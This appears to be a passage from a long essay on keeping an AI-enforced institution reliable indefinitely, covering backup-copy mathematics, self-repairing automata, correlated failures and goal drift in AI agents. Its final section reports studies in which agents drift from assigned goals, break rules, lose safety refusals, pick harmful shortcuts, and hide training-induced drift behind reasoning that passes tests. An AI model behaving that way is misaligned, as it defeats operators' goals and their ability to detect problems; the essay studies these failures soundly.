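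In *Survival Strategies*, Eubanks (2008) calls a sequence of risks survivable if it passes this test. In one of his examples, each year's hazard is 60% of the previous year's. The chance of surviving forever then equals the chance of surviving two and a half years at the first year's hazard.

A falling hazard does not prevent eventual failure if it falls too slowly. Suppose a system's risk of failure is 1% in the first year, 1/2% in the second, 1/3% in the third, and so on. The system has about an 81% chance of lasting a billion years and an even chance of lasting around 10³⁰ years. But the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit, so the system is certain to fail eventually. During the first billion years, an observer could hardly distinguish it from a system that might last forever.

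### How slowly the copies can grow

Adding copies can make the total risk finite. Eubanks considers an archivist who starts with one hard drive, adds another each year, and rebuilds any that fail. If each drive has a 50% chance of failing in a year, the data still have a 29% chance of lasting forever.

Sandberg and Armstrong (2012), in *Indefinite survival through backup copies*, prove that far fewer copies will do. Suppose each copy has a probability μ of being lost in a year, independently of the others, and survivors replace all losses before the next year begins. With N(t) copies, the chance of losing all of them in year t is μ^N(t). Now let the number of copies grow as a logarithm:

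N(t) = logₐ t, with a between 1 and 1/μ

The yearly risk is then

μ^(logₐ t) = t^(−s), where s = ln(1/μ)/ln a

Because a is smaller than 1/μ, s is greater than 1, so the sum of t^(−s) over all years is finite. By the test above, the chance of never losing every copy is positive. If a were 1/μ or more, s would be at most 1 and the sum would be infinite, so some logarithmic schedules are too slow.

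Suppose each copy has a 1% risk per year and the operator keeps

N(t) = 2 + 0.434 ln t

copies, rounded up to a whole number. Since 0.434 ln t is the logarithm of t to base 10, this amounts to one extra copy each time the age grows tenfold. The operator needs 8 copies after a million years and 11 after a billion. Without the rounding, the risk in year t is 0.0001/t². Over all years this adds up to 0.0001 × π²/6, or about 0.00016, so the chance of never losing all the copies is about 99.98%. More than half of the total risk falls in the first year, when there are only two copies.

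The operator also has to replace losses. Each year, an average of μN(t) copies disappear, so the number of new copies required is

μN(t) + N(t + 1) − N(t)

After a million years, the operator is making 0.08 new copies a year, or one every twelve or thirteen years, and almost all of them are replacements. The total over the million years is about 76,000 copies.

Sandberg and Armstrong give a different formula for the copying rate, which approaches 1/μ. With a 1% risk that would mean a rate of 100, and safer copies would need more copying, which can't be right. Their formula would make sense if μ were the proportion of copies that survive, but they define it as the proportion that are destroyed. If each survivor has to account for R copies the following year, itself included, the correct rate is

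R = N(t + 1)/((1 − μ)N(t))

This approaches 1/(1 − μ), or 1.01 in the example, so each survivor makes about one new copy a century. The slip does not affect the theorem or their conclusion that the required copying rate stays bounded.

If each copy also becomes safer with time, the operator needs even fewer copies. Sandberg and Armstrong note that a single backup is enough when a copy's risk falls in proportion to 1/t. The probability that both copies fail together is then proportional to 1/t², which has a finite sum over time.

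All of this depends on a system that detects lost copies and replaces them correctly. Sandberg and Armstrong suggest running several such systems independently, with another level above to replace any that break, and further levels above that. The result would be a slowly growing tree of copies and the systems that maintain them. They expect errors in this structure, and outside events that affect every copy, to eventually become a far greater risk than losing all the copies through separate failures.

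### Repair without a caretaker

A memory could also repair itself if every part checked its neighbours. Mathematicians study this with cellular automata, which are grids of cells that all update by the same rule, based only on the states of nearby cells. In a noisy automaton, each cell has a small chance of ending each step in the wrong state. Mathematicians start all the cells at 0 or all at 1 and ask how long the starting value can still be recovered from the grid.

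A single row of cells shows why this is difficult. Each cell stores a copy of the same data and repeatedly adopts the majority version among its own copy and those of its two neighbours. If one cell has a wrong copy, its neighbours outvote it. But if ten cells in a row have the same wrong version, those in the middle see only agreement, and those at the ends keep the wrong version because one neighbour shares it. Random errors then move the ends back and forth, and wrong stretches sometimes grow until they meet. Gács reports that Lawrence Gray proved that simple majority voting in a row always loses the stored data eventually.

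A flat grid is better but still vulnerable. Suppose each cell takes the majority state among itself and its four neighbours. Without noise, a square patch of errors does not shrink, and if noise favours the wrong state even slightly, a large patch grows.

The mathematician Andrei Toom found a rule that lets a grid of cells correct its own errors: each cell takes the majority value of itself, its northern neighbour and its eastern neighbour. In a triangular patch of wrong cells whose slanted side faces north-east, each cell on that side has correct neighbours to the north and east, so it becomes correct at the next step. Correct cells just outside the other two sides have at most one wrong value among the three that count, so the patch can't spread there. The triangle loses a layer at every step, and a patch 100 cells wide disappears in about 100 steps. Noise slows the shrinking but does not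 stop it, even if all the errors favour the same wrong value. Toom proved that on an infinite grid, with little enough noise, the cells retain a memory of their starting state for ever. Simulations suggest that an error rate of up to about 6% per step is low enough.

Many researchers had believed that no single row of noisy cells could do the same. Gács (1986) disproved this with a row of cells organised into blocks. Each block acts as one cell of a more reliable row, whose cells form larger blocks, and so on indefinitely. *Squeezing codes* (2025) describes the construction as "extremely complicated". In *Reliable Cellular Automata with Self-Organization*, Gács adds that remembering even one bit in a single row of cells seems to require all the organisation needed for general fault-tolerant computing.

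These memories last forever only if the grid is infinite. In a grid of n cells where each cell ends up wrong with a probability of at least ε, the chance that noise puts every cell in the wrong state in a single step is at least εⁿ. For 100 cells and an error rate of 1%, that is 10⁻²⁰⁰ per step. This chance doesn't shrink over time, so the grid eventually loses the stored information. *Information contraction in noisy binary neural networks and its implications* (2021) likewise shows that the memory time of n noisy cells can grow at most exponentially with n.

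The memory time of finite versions of Toom's grid grows exponentially with their size. If the hazard of a grid L cells wide is about e^(−cL), the operator can keep the total risk finite by widening the grid in proportion to the logarithm of its age, much as in Sandberg and Armstrong's theorem. Computing requires a similar amount of redundancy. Gács and John Reif built a three-dimensional automaton that uses Toom's rule to protect a running computation. For a computation with S cells and T steps, the number of copies of each symbol has to grow only as the square of log(ST).

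Tests of such memories on small grids can show exponential gains that do not continue on larger ones. *Brownian ratchets and pumps universally simulate many-body active dynamics* (2026), which models Toom's rule physically, distinguishes conditions in which the memory is good from those in which it is bad. In both, memory time at first grows exponentially with grid size. In bad conditions, the growth stops at a critical size, and memory time then declines to a plateau.

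Two-dimensional rules other than Toom's can also preserve information. *Exploring the Landscape of Non-Equilibrium Memories with Neural Cellular Automata* (2025) reports a machine-learning search that found rules that correct errors quite differently from Toom's, including some that preserve information only when there is noise.

All these results assume that faults can change the value a cell holds but not the rule it follows. A real machine keeps its repair rule in memory or wiring that can break, so someone still has to maintain those parts. Like the petabyte calculation, the theorems show what error correction can achieve when maintenance takes care of worn hardware.

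### Physical limits on adding copies

Copies need matter and space, and an institution can reach at most a sphere whose radius grows at the speed of light, so the number of copies can grow at most as the cube of time. Sandberg and Armstrong add that the universe's accelerating expansion will eventually put distant galaxies out of reach, after which the number of copies can't grow. The hazard then stops falling, and the probability of surviving forever is again zero. Matter that can store information may also be unstable in the very long run.

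The number of copies grows only logarithmically, so an institution would reach other limits before it ran out of room for them. In the example, the schedule would not reach a cap of 1,000 copies until the age of 10⁹⁹⁸ years, long after usable resources had run out.

Heat limits how densely an operator can pack self-repairing memory. Correcting an error erases information, which releases heat. Gács points out that cells in a three-dimensional block correct errors constantly, so the heat grows with the block's volume but can escape only through its surface. The operator therefore can't make such a block arbitrarily large.

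Distance also slows repair. Copies around different stars would be safe from many disasters that could destroy several sites on Earth, but light takes more than four years to reach even the star nearest the Sun. News of a loss and the data for a replacement would together take at least eight and a half years to arrive. If five sites each had a 1% yearly risk of loss, waiting that long for each repair would make losing all five about 4,000 times as likely as with yearly repair. The operator has to weigh slower repair against the protection that distance gives, or keep several copies around each star.

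### Being many or being smart

Copying works only if the survival of any one copy counts as success. Eubanks notes that this is true of data but not of an original oil painting. He contrasts two ways to last, being many and being smart. Living things mostly use the first, spreading varied copies across many environments. A single civilisation, or any other system that can't copy itself, has to use the second and predict dangers well enough to avoid them.

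He illustrates the difference with a game in which acting brings another year of life on safe turns and death on dangerous ones, while waiting does neither. Suppose every odd-numbered turn seems safe, but turn 999 and every later odd multiple of 999 are deadly. In a varied population, some members happen to wait on turn 999, and they survive and multiply. A single player that has learned only that odd turns are safe acts on turn 999 and dies, after nearly 500 successes. To survive, it would have needed to find the deeper pattern from other evidence. Since lasting forever requires the yearly risk to keep falling, the single player has to keep getting better at prediction forever.

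Eubanks sees another danger for a smart system that can change its own rules. It may need to change them to adapt, but it must also ensure that no series of changes leads it to abandon self-preservation. He compares this to the halting problem of determining whether a program will eventually stop, which Alan Turing proved no general procedure can solve for every program. The comparison implies that no method works for all systems, but a proof about one particular system may still be possible, especially if that system is designed to be easy to analyse. Eubanks himself recommends work on tools for such proofs.

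His attempt to quantify the danger is less convincing. He multiplies the chance of survival by 1 − Ω, where Ω is the probability that a randomly generated program halts. An institution's designers would not choose its programs at random, so Ω is weak evidence about those programs' chance of failure.

An AI-enforced arrangement with thousands of copies could still resemble Eubanks's single player. If every copy ran the same model and reached the same decision, they would all act on the deadly turn. His populations survive because their members differ, but error correction removes differences between copies. The operator could vary the hardware, sites and surrounding software, but every copy would have to enforce the same rule.

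## Why do redundant copies fail together?

Five copies protect data against separate accidents, but a single event that reaches all five can destroy the data. Reliability engineers use the term common-cause failure when one event or shared fault disables several redundant copies. Such failures can be far rarer than ordinary ones and still determine how long the whole system lasts, because adding copies doesn't prevent them.

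### One loss in a thousand

The beta-factor model, which engineers have used since the 1970s to assess nuclear plants, puts the problem into one formula. A fraction β of each copy's failures come from causes that hit every copy, while the rest hit one copy at a time. If each of N copies has a probability q of failing in a day, and the operator replaces failed copies before the next day, the daily chance of losing them all is about

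βq + ((1 − β)q)^N

Each extra copy shrinks the second term, but N does not appear in the first.

In the petabyte calculation, Finnveden gave each of five sites a daily risk of 0.001 and in effect set β to zero. The table shows the average time to lose every site, with and without a small shared risk.

| Sites | If all losses are independent | If one loss in 1,000 strikes every site |
|---|---|---|
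| 1 | 2.7 years | 2.7 years |
| 2 | 2,700 years | 1,400 years |
| 3 | 2.7 million years | 2,700 years |
| 5 | 2.7 trillion years | 2,700 years |
| 100 | 3 × 10²⁹⁷ years | 2,700 years |

Sites beyond the third add almost nothing. Shared losses would be no more likely than five independent losses on the same day only if at most one loss in 10¹² struck every site. A mean life of a billion years is a weaker requirement, but it still needs a β below about 3 in a billion.

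Operating records cannot confirm a β that low. If five sites ran for a century without a shared loss, the operator could conclude with 95% confidence only that β was below about 8%. Butler and Finelli likewise argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that, when the required failure rate is extremely low, experiments cannot justify assuming that separately written programs fail independently.

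Copies can also fail together because their risks rise at the same time, even if no single event strikes them all. Suppose each site's average daily risk is still 0.001, but on one day in a hundred, perhaps during a heatwave, it rises to 0.05 everywhere. Even if the sites fail independently on those days, the average daily chance of losing all five is about 0.01 × 0.05⁵, or 3 in a billion, which is roughly three million times the chance under constant risk. Each extra copy still reduces the chance of losing them all, but about twentyfold instead of a thousandfold.

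Disk drives have bad periods of this kind. When Amer and Long forecast yearly failures for 169 combinations of drive model and year, only 44% of the outcomes fell within ranges meant to contain 95% of them. Allowing for good and bad years, both across the fleet and for particular models, raised this to 92%. These results do not measure how often drives in the same storage array fail together. An earlier study of Google's storage clusters, which Amer and Long cite, provides more direct evidence. It found that machines often became unavailable in correlated bursts, and that disk failures caused only a small part of this unavailability.

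Sandberg and Armstrong expect shared risks to outweigh separate losses eventually, but they show that partial dependence is less serious. If a fraction r of the copies always survive or fail together and the rest fail independently, it takes (N − 1)/(1 − r) copies to match N independent ones. With r at 90%, it takes 70 copies to match eight independent ones.

A tree of independent copy-management systems protects against shared causes of failure within the scheme, such as a program that overlooks lost copies, but not against an outside disaster. It also requires the management systems to fail independently, and they can share causes of failure just as the copies can.

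### What the copies have in common

A shared location is the easiest common cause of failure to remove, at least for local disasters. Blum and Beyer (2018), in *Achieving Digital Permanence*, advise storing copies in different failure domains, meaning parts of a system that the same accident should not reach. Distance doesn't protect copies from a design fault they share. Knight and Leveson, whose experiment appears below, mention an aircraft that crashed because one vibration affected all three parts of a triply redundant system.

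Copies may also share a supplier. In 2014, one Seagate drive model failed in large numbers at Backblaze. If sites on five continents had all bought that model, they could all have lost many drives in the same year.

A software update can reach every site within minutes, and error correction may then make a bad update permanent. Once three of five sites have accepted a corrupted file, correction by majority vote overwrites the two good copies. Blum and Beyer distinguish backups, which protect operations from accidents and neglect, from archives, which protect a record from change. An archive that the update system cannot alter would preserve the original, but someone would still have to decide when to trust it over the live copies.

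The repair mechanism is also a shared cause of failure, because it needs access to every copy. According to Blum and Beyer, disaster recovery most often fails because part of the recovery plan has become obsolete. For example, access permissions expire, or new staff do not know the instructions. This is wear-out in a part that is normally idle, so it stays hidden until an emergency. Blum and Beyer recommend regular practice, including actual switches from one site to another.

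### The outage of October 2025

An outage at Amazon Web Services (AWS), the largest cloud provider, began in automation meant to keep its DynamoDB database available. According to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025), the outage started at 11:48 PM Pacific time on October 19 and lasted about fourteen and a half hours. It affected one region, in Northern Virginia, but InfoQ (2025) reports that it disrupted most AWS services there, because many of them depend on DynamoDB.

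The fault was in the automated system that maintains DynamoDB's DNS records, which other programs use to find the database. For resilience, AWS ran three copies of the program that applies planned changes to these records, each in a separate location. One copy fell behind and wrote an old plan over a newer one. Another copy, which was clearing out outdated plans, deleted the old plan just after it took effect, and this removed every address for the database in that region. None of the three copies could repair the records, so staff had to fix them by hand.

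Automated repair caused more trouble during the recovery. AWS's load balancers, which spread traffic over many servers, had connection errors from 5:30 AM to 2:09 PM. Their health checks sometimes failed for working servers whose network settings had not yet arrived, so the automation took those servers out of service. Engineers restored capacity by turning off the automatic failover.

The outage came from an unlucky interaction between two of the three programs, not from a broken part they all shared. More copies can increase this danger, because three programs have three pairs that might interfere with each other, while ten have 45. The several copy-management systems that Sandberg and Armstrong suggest running would therefore need safeguards against interference as well as against separate breakdowns. People outside the automation could step in at AWS, but an arrangement run entirely by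 AI systems would need some other outside means of intervention.

### A floor under a quantum memory

Google's quantum computing researchers measured the effect of common causes directly in *Quantum error correction below the surface code threshold* (2024). They stored a single bit across more and more qubits, the basic units of a quantum computer, and repeatedly corrected errors. Adding qubits steadily reduced the error rate until it reached a floor set by bursts of errors that hit too many qubits at once for the code to correct. These bursts occurred about once an hour, or once in 3 billion correction cycles.

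On an earlier Google chip, high-energy events such as cosmic-ray strikes kept the error rate from falling below about one in 600,000 cycles. The researchers redesigned the chip to be less sensitive to these events, which lowered that limit several thousandfold but revealed a different kind of error burst, whose cause they did not yet know. Engineers can therefore reduce some common causes of failure, even though adding qubits does not. They have to find each cause separately, and the next one may become visible only after they remove the previous one.

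### Programs that share mistakes

The usual proposal for avoiding shared faults in software is N-version programming, in which several teams write the same program separately and a vote chooses among the outputs. Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), tested whether such programs fail independently. Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each version had to pass 200 acceptance tests before the researchers ran it on a million more.

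Six of the programs never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the tests. But Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) reports that two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests, compared with about 127 expected if their failures had been independent. On two tests, eight programs failed at once.

Roughly half the faults involved more than one program. For example, four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gave wrong results in borderline cases because of limited numerical precision. Each shared fault that Knight and Leveson had analysed appeared in programs from both universities, so the distance between the programmers had not prevented these faults.

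Knight and Leveson suggest, as one explanation, that testing catches peculiar mistakes more easily than common human misconceptions. If so, β can rise as quality improves. Suppose 1% of a program's failures come from shared faults, and testing eliminates 90% of the other failures but none of the shared ones. The program is now much more reliable, but shared faults cause 9% of its remaining failures and are as likely as before to make several versions fail together.

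In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI systems instead of students. They used 23 models and three programming languages, and 48 of the 69 attempts passed the acceptance tests. Two or more programs failed together on 429 tests, compared with the 115 expected if they had failed independently. The most common mistake was to use the circle passing through three points when the task needed the smallest circle containing them. It appeared in different programming languages and in models from different companies.

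Voting still helped considerably. A single program failed 387 of the million tests on average, while a trio failed only 131, and 68% of trios never failed. The benefit varied between trios because a vote removes a fault completely if only one member has it, but not at all if two members share it. If 18 of the 48 programs shared a fault that appeared on the same 419 tests, 5,406 of the 17,296 possible trios would include at least two of those programs. The average trio would then fail 131 tests, almost exactly as observed.

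*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) tested this more broadly, using solutions to 224 programming problems written by twelve language models. Voting among five solutions raised average reliability from 0.88 to 0.91, which was 44% of the gain expected if the solutions had failed independently. When all five came from one model, that share was 24%. Telling a model to reason step by step or to be unconventional barely changed which tests it failed. Failures also overlapped more on edge cases, such as the largest permitted input, where a backup would be most useful.

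### Models that choose the same wrong answer

An AI-enforced arrangement would also need models to make judgments, and their errors overlap there too. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked at random. Models from the same company agreed more, but so did accurate models from different companies, so better models may not make better backups for each other.

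Mistakes in the answer key could produce some of this agreement, since good models would agree on a right answer that the key marks as wrong. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) checked for this in numerical estimates by 15 small models. An audit flagged 5.5% of the key's answers as possibly wrong, but removing those questions changed the models' shared error by only about 5%. The models' average errors on each question had a correlation of 0.83, or 0.60 to 0.69 on measures less sensitive to extreme values.

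Statisticians can express such correlation as a loss of votes. Suppose n voters are each right with probability p, and their errors have an average pairwise correlation ρ. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) gives the variance of the share who are right as

(p(1 − p)/n) × (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

With independent voters, the last factor would be 1. The panel is therefore worth only

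n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent votes, which approaches 1/ρ however large the panel becomes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured a correlation of 0.39 among nine models from seven families, which judged whether one sentence followed from another. The nine were worth 2.2 independent votes, and no number of similar models could exceed 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 questions, when independence predicted fewer than one. Even when they all agreed, they were right only 91% of the time.

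Kohli's questions were partly a matter of opinion, because the correct answer was whatever most of 100 people had chosen. But models also share errors on questions that facts can settle. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of three companies' models, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote among 15 models was right on 84% of questions and the best single model on 91%, although for 98% of the questions at least one of the models was right.

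Some pairs of models look much more independent. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) found a correlation of only 0.12 between Claude's and Gemini's scores on 62 tasks, while several other models averaged 0.90 with each other. Yet in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, versions of Claude and Gemini had a correlation of 0.74. If two models fail separately on one kind of task, an operator can't assume that they will do so on another.

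### A majority vote among copies of one model

A language model can answer the same question differently each time because it chooses its words partly at random. Voting across several answers removes this variation very well. *Shared Item-Level Error* found correlations of only −0.01 to 0.03 between the random parts of two answers from the same model. But voting doesn't remove the model's typical error. *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) explains that with enough samples from one model, accuracy approaches the share of questions on which the model's most common answer is right.

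Suppose a river board asks copies of one model to settle disputes that have two possible answers. In 95% of disputes, each copy has a 90% chance of being right. In the other 5%, the board's charter is misleading, and each copy has only a 30% chance. Overall, a single copy is right 87% of the time. A majority vote among 101 copies is right about 95% of the time, and a million copies would do no better. When the charter is misleading, the vote is almost always wrong, while a single copy would still be right 30% of the time.

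Dissenting votes are still useful. If about 30 of the 101 copies disagree, the board could pass the case to a slower procedure instead of accepting the result. But there is no such warning when the model is confidently wrong every time, or when an attacker finds an argument that reliably misleads one copy, because the same argument will mislead the others.

Forethought suggests having many AI systems with slightly different backgrounds vote to correct value drift that is effectively random. The evidence supports that limited use, but gives no reason to expect a vote to correct a goal that training distorted before the operator made the copies. Every copy would have the same distorted goal, and error correction would preserve it.

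Using different models helps, but correlation still leaves a floor. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) treats each model's tendency to err as partly shared and partly its own. If each model has accuracy α and the shared part gives these tendencies a correlation ρ, the error rate of an unlimited number of voters approaches

Φ(Φ⁻¹(1 − α)/√ρ)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For models that are 90% accurate and have a correlation of 0.5, the vote is still wrong 3.5% of the time. With independent models, the error would fall to zero.

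### What diversity can and cannot buy

Diversity has moderate measured benefits. In *SynthAVE* (2026), which used 21 combinations of model and prompt to check product labels, errors had a correlation of 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 between families. The panel was equivalent to about 2.6 independent votes, though it outperformed each of its members. Ron and colleagues' trios cut the average number of failures to a third. That is a worthwhile improvement over one program, but in the five-site example, β had to fall from one in a thousand to one in a trillion.

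Deliberate design may prevent more joint failures than buying from different suppliers. Knight and Leveson point out that hardware engineers look for ways in which all the parts could fail together and change the design to remove them, rather than relying on chance to make designs differ. This can eliminate only the causes that engineers think of.

It is also easier to use diverse systems to raise an alarm when they disagree than to choose an answer by vote. Knight and Leveson describe two programs that controlled the slats and flaps on the wings of the Airbus A310. If their outputs differed by too much, the system disconnected and the crew relied on backup procedures. Swedish railways used a similar pair that turned the signals red when the programs disagreed. Both designs need a safe state to fall back on, which an institution may not have. If a river board suspends enforcement whenever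 its models disagree, for example, towns can take as much water as they like in the meantime.

Running different systems also takes more work. Blum and Beyer warn that combining many storage platforms can become overwhelming. An operator using AI models of different designs would have to check that they all pursued the same goal, and repeat the check whenever one changed. A test that works for one model may miss a problem in another.

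An invented example shows how these costs could outweigh the benefit. Suppose that with only one model design, shared faults carry a 1% risk per century of ending the arrangement, and that this risk falls in proportion to the number of designs. Each design also adds a 0.04% risk per century that it will pursue the wrong goal and do fatal damage by itself. With k designs, the total risk per century is roughly

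1%/k + 0.04% × k

One design gives 1.04%, five give 0.4%, and 25 give 1.04% again. The operator could reduce the second term by requiring a majority to agree before any system acts, but this protects only against designs that go wrong separately.

A flaw in the rule would affect every design, however many the operator used. Knight and Leveson did not think their specification had caused the shared faults, but Ron and colleagues traced a smaller group of failures to its ambiguity about how to compare angles. A charter written in ordinary language would leave far more room for ambiguity. Models that follow it faithfully may disagree about what an ambiguous passage requires, but they will all enforce a clear mistake.

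## Do AI systems drift as they run and learn?

In experiments, AI agents drift from the goals people give them, especially after a long record of contrary behaviour builds up or after they learn from their own work. Restarting an agent with an empty memory undoes this kind of drift, but it also discards what the agent has learned. A restart does not help a model whose training data is out of date.

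Forethought distinguishes value drift, an unintended change in what a system pursues, from damaged data. Error correction can ensure that a computer stores data and runs programs correctly, but it does not prevent unpredictable changes that result from correct processing. Suppose a river board's model learns from ten years of complaints and comes to favour the towns that complain most. Because no data was corrupted, error correction would have nothing to repair and would preserve the new bias in every copy.

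### Three routes to drift

An AI system that enforces a rule has to keep learning facts and adjusting its methods. If its goal were stored in a separate file, this learning would not change the goal, because the operator could keep several copies of the file and leave them alone. But humans seem to hold their values as a mixture of heuristics, intuitions and habits of thought, and Forethought says advanced AI might do the same.

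Kaplan (2026) points out in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* that changing a language model's parameters for one task can alter its behaviour on any other. He cites an experiment in which Betley and colleagues trained a model to write insecure computer code. The model then claimed, in answer to unrelated questions, that AI should enslave humanity. The same code had little effect when the training data presented it as educational.

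A goal can also drift because its terms change meaning. Forethought relates this to what de Blanc (2011) called an ontological crisis, in which an agent adopts a new picture of the world that may not include the things its goal referred to. Suppose a charter divides "the river's water" between the towns, and the board's model later finds that most of the flow runs underground and also feeds the next valley. The charter's text hasn't changed, but the model now has to decide what the phrase covers, a question the founders never considered.

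An operator could avoid both problems by stopping all learning, but a fixed model becomes less accurate as the world changes. Engineers call this data drift in deployed models. If 1% of the facts a model relies on go out of date each year, about 90% still hold after ten years and 37% after a hundred. This is wear-out by the test in the first section, because a model trained this year would do better than the old one. The old model's actions may serve its goal less well every year, even though the goal has not changed.

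### Goals that give way during a run

An agent, in this research, is a language model that uses tools to carry out a task over many steps. At each step it reads its context, which contains its instructions and a record of what it has done so far. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, tested whether agents keep to a goal as this record grows. Each agent managed a simulated investment fund, with instructions either to maximise profit or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. It then received news stories and emails that put pressure on it to pursue the other goal, though none contained an order to switch. Arike and colleagues scored drift from 0 to 1 based on the agent's trades.

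All four models, from 2024, drifted to some extent. When the instructions only stated the goal, scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 for the profit goal and from 0.25 to 0.37 for the emissions goal. Telling the agents to pursue only that goal and ignore the other reduced drift considerably.

The agents had more difficulty in another test, where they had to pursue profit as a temporary means before returning to the goal of cutting emissions. The longer they pursued profit, the more they drifted afterwards. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 steps, whereas Claude 3.5 Sonnet hardly drifted after 64 steps and more than 90,000 tokens (short pieces of text). The agents failed to sell their old holdings more often than they made wrong purchases.

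To find the cause of the drift, Arike and colleagues replaced the temporary phase with meaningless filler of the same length. Most drift scores fell sharply, so distance from the original instructions was not the main cause. When they replaced the agent's own earlier responses with random strings, drift grew with the number of such examples. Agents therefore seem to imitate the pattern of their past behaviour. Most of the correlations behind this explanation were not statistically significant, and the researchers call the evidence only suggestive.

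Newer models drift much less on the original test. *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo et al., 2026) found almost no drift over 30 steps of pressure in any model tested except GPT-4o mini. But when the newer models took over a run in which GPT-4o mini had already drifted, several continued in the same direction. Across the trading tests, only GPT-5.1 consistently returned to the assigned goal. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 reasoned before acting, it usually identified the right goal but did not fully pursue it. A second simulation, set in a hospital emergency room, suggested that the effect of inheriting a run depends heavily on the setting.

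Inherited drift matters for permanence because AI systems in a long-lived institution would constantly take over work from their predecessors. A model that passes every test on its own might still drift after reading the files they left. Menon and colleagues also found that models can fail to change when they should. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept pursuing the old goal after the researchers rewrote the instructions midway to reverse it. If an institution's charter allows amendments, an AI system that ignores one has also failed.

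A model's training affects the direction in which it drifts. In *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents twelve tasks and a rule to follow, such as skipping a repeated security check to save time. The code included comments with arguments against the rule. GPT-5 mini obeyed at first, but by the ninth task it broke the rule in every run. It drifted far less when the rule was to prioritise security and the comments contained arguments for speed. The tasks were in random order, so harder tasks at the end cannot explain the increase in violations, but the comments accumulating in the context might.

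Models may therefore drift fastest from a written rule when it conflicts with values from training. Saebo and colleagues warn that anyone who can edit the code could exploit this by inventing security concerns. Models can also act against their trained values. For example, Grok Code Fast 1 broke a privacy rule when comments in the code stressed the usefulness of complete data.

Agents may also lose track of a long task without anyone pressuring them. Backlund and Petersson (2025), cited by Menon and colleagues, found that models differed greatly in how well they followed a complex goal over a long period.

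### Drift that outlasts the run

A run's context disappears when the run ends, unless the agent saves some of it. *Agent Drift* (2026), a paper on multi-agent systems, argues that agents can drift without any change to their parameters, because shared memory feeds their earlier behaviour back into later decisions.

Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, measured drift in agents that learn from experience. A coding agent built on Qwen3-Coder-480B initially refused 99.4% of requests for harmful code. It then completed three rounds of ordinary programming tasks and wrote down the strategies that worked. With these notes in its context, it refused 54.4%, although the model's parameters had not changed.

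Other agents learned shortcuts from records of which actions had earned good feedback. In one case, a medical agent offered reassurance and suggested deep breathing to a user who had been shot. Leading models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, chose such harmful shortcuts in more than 60% of cases, but never did so without these records. The researchers wrote the 40 case histories to test for this fault, so the percentage does not show how often it would occur in ordinary use.

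Shao and colleagues let two small models train themselves for 200 steps on tasks the models had generated. They checked the models' safety every ten steps and found that it declined gradually. Regular tests would let an operator notice a gradual decline while it was still small, but a sudden decline could cause harm before the next test.

People also change models deliberately, and the model's name may stay the same. Kaplan reports that Kirgis and colleagues tested ChatGPT-5 twice under the same model name, two months apart, and found that the balance between harmful and helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed.

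Testing after every update would help only if the tests could detect the change. Kaplan trained two small models on medical advice and varied how much of it was subtly harmful. When one of them, Qwen3.5-9B, reasoned in writing before answering, its answers looked like those of a model trained on sound advice, even when three-quarters of its training advice was harmful. But the model had still drifted. Measurements of its internal state shifted steadily as the harmful share rose, and its answers also worsened steadily when reasoning was switched off.

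Kaplan induced this drift deliberately, so his results don't show how often ordinary updates have the same effect. But they show that passing a test under one setting is weak evidence that a system would pass under another. An operator who restores a tested state and then turns reasoning off to save money may be running an untested configuration.

### Does the risk of failure rise during a task?

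A separate dispute concerns how an agent's chance of failing changes as it works through a single task. The data come from METR, which measures an agent's time horizon, the length of task (in the time a person would need) that the agent completes half the time. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) describes how opinion shifted. In 2025, Toby Ord observed that a constant hazard per minute of human working time fitted METR's data well. At a constant hazard, an agent that completed half of one-hour tasks would complete a quarter of two-hour tasks and an eighth of three-hour tasks.

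In January 2026, Fergus Hamilton fitted Weibull curves instead and found shape parameters between 0.6 and 0.9 for the best models and about 0.37 for humans. Values below 1 imply a falling hazard. Ord then changed his mind and concluded that an agent's hazard probably declines as a task goes on.

Zhao argues that METR's curve cannot support this conclusion, because it compares short tasks with different, longer ones. Some tasks suit an agent better than others, and those it still completes at great length may simply be the ones that suit it. The average hazard can then fall even if the hazard within each task is constant, as it did for groups of boards in the first section. METR's success curve has the form

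S(t) = 1/(1 + (t/h)^β)

where t is the human time and h is the time horizon. Zhao shows that whenever β is 1 or less, a mixture of tasks with constant hazards could produce exactly this curve. So could a mixture of tasks with rising hazards.

Running the same tasks repeatedly shows how much an agent's chance of success varies from task to task, because the more it varies, the more often runs of the same task agree. Suppose an agent succeeds at half of all one-hour tasks. If it has an independent 50% chance of success on every run of every task, two runs of the same task both succeed 25% of the time. If it always completes half of the tasks and never completes the others, both runs succeed 50% of the time.

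Zhao turns this into a test of the hazard's direction. If the hazard within each task follows a Weibull curve with shape k, then

P(two runs both succeed at length t) = S(2^(1/k) × t)

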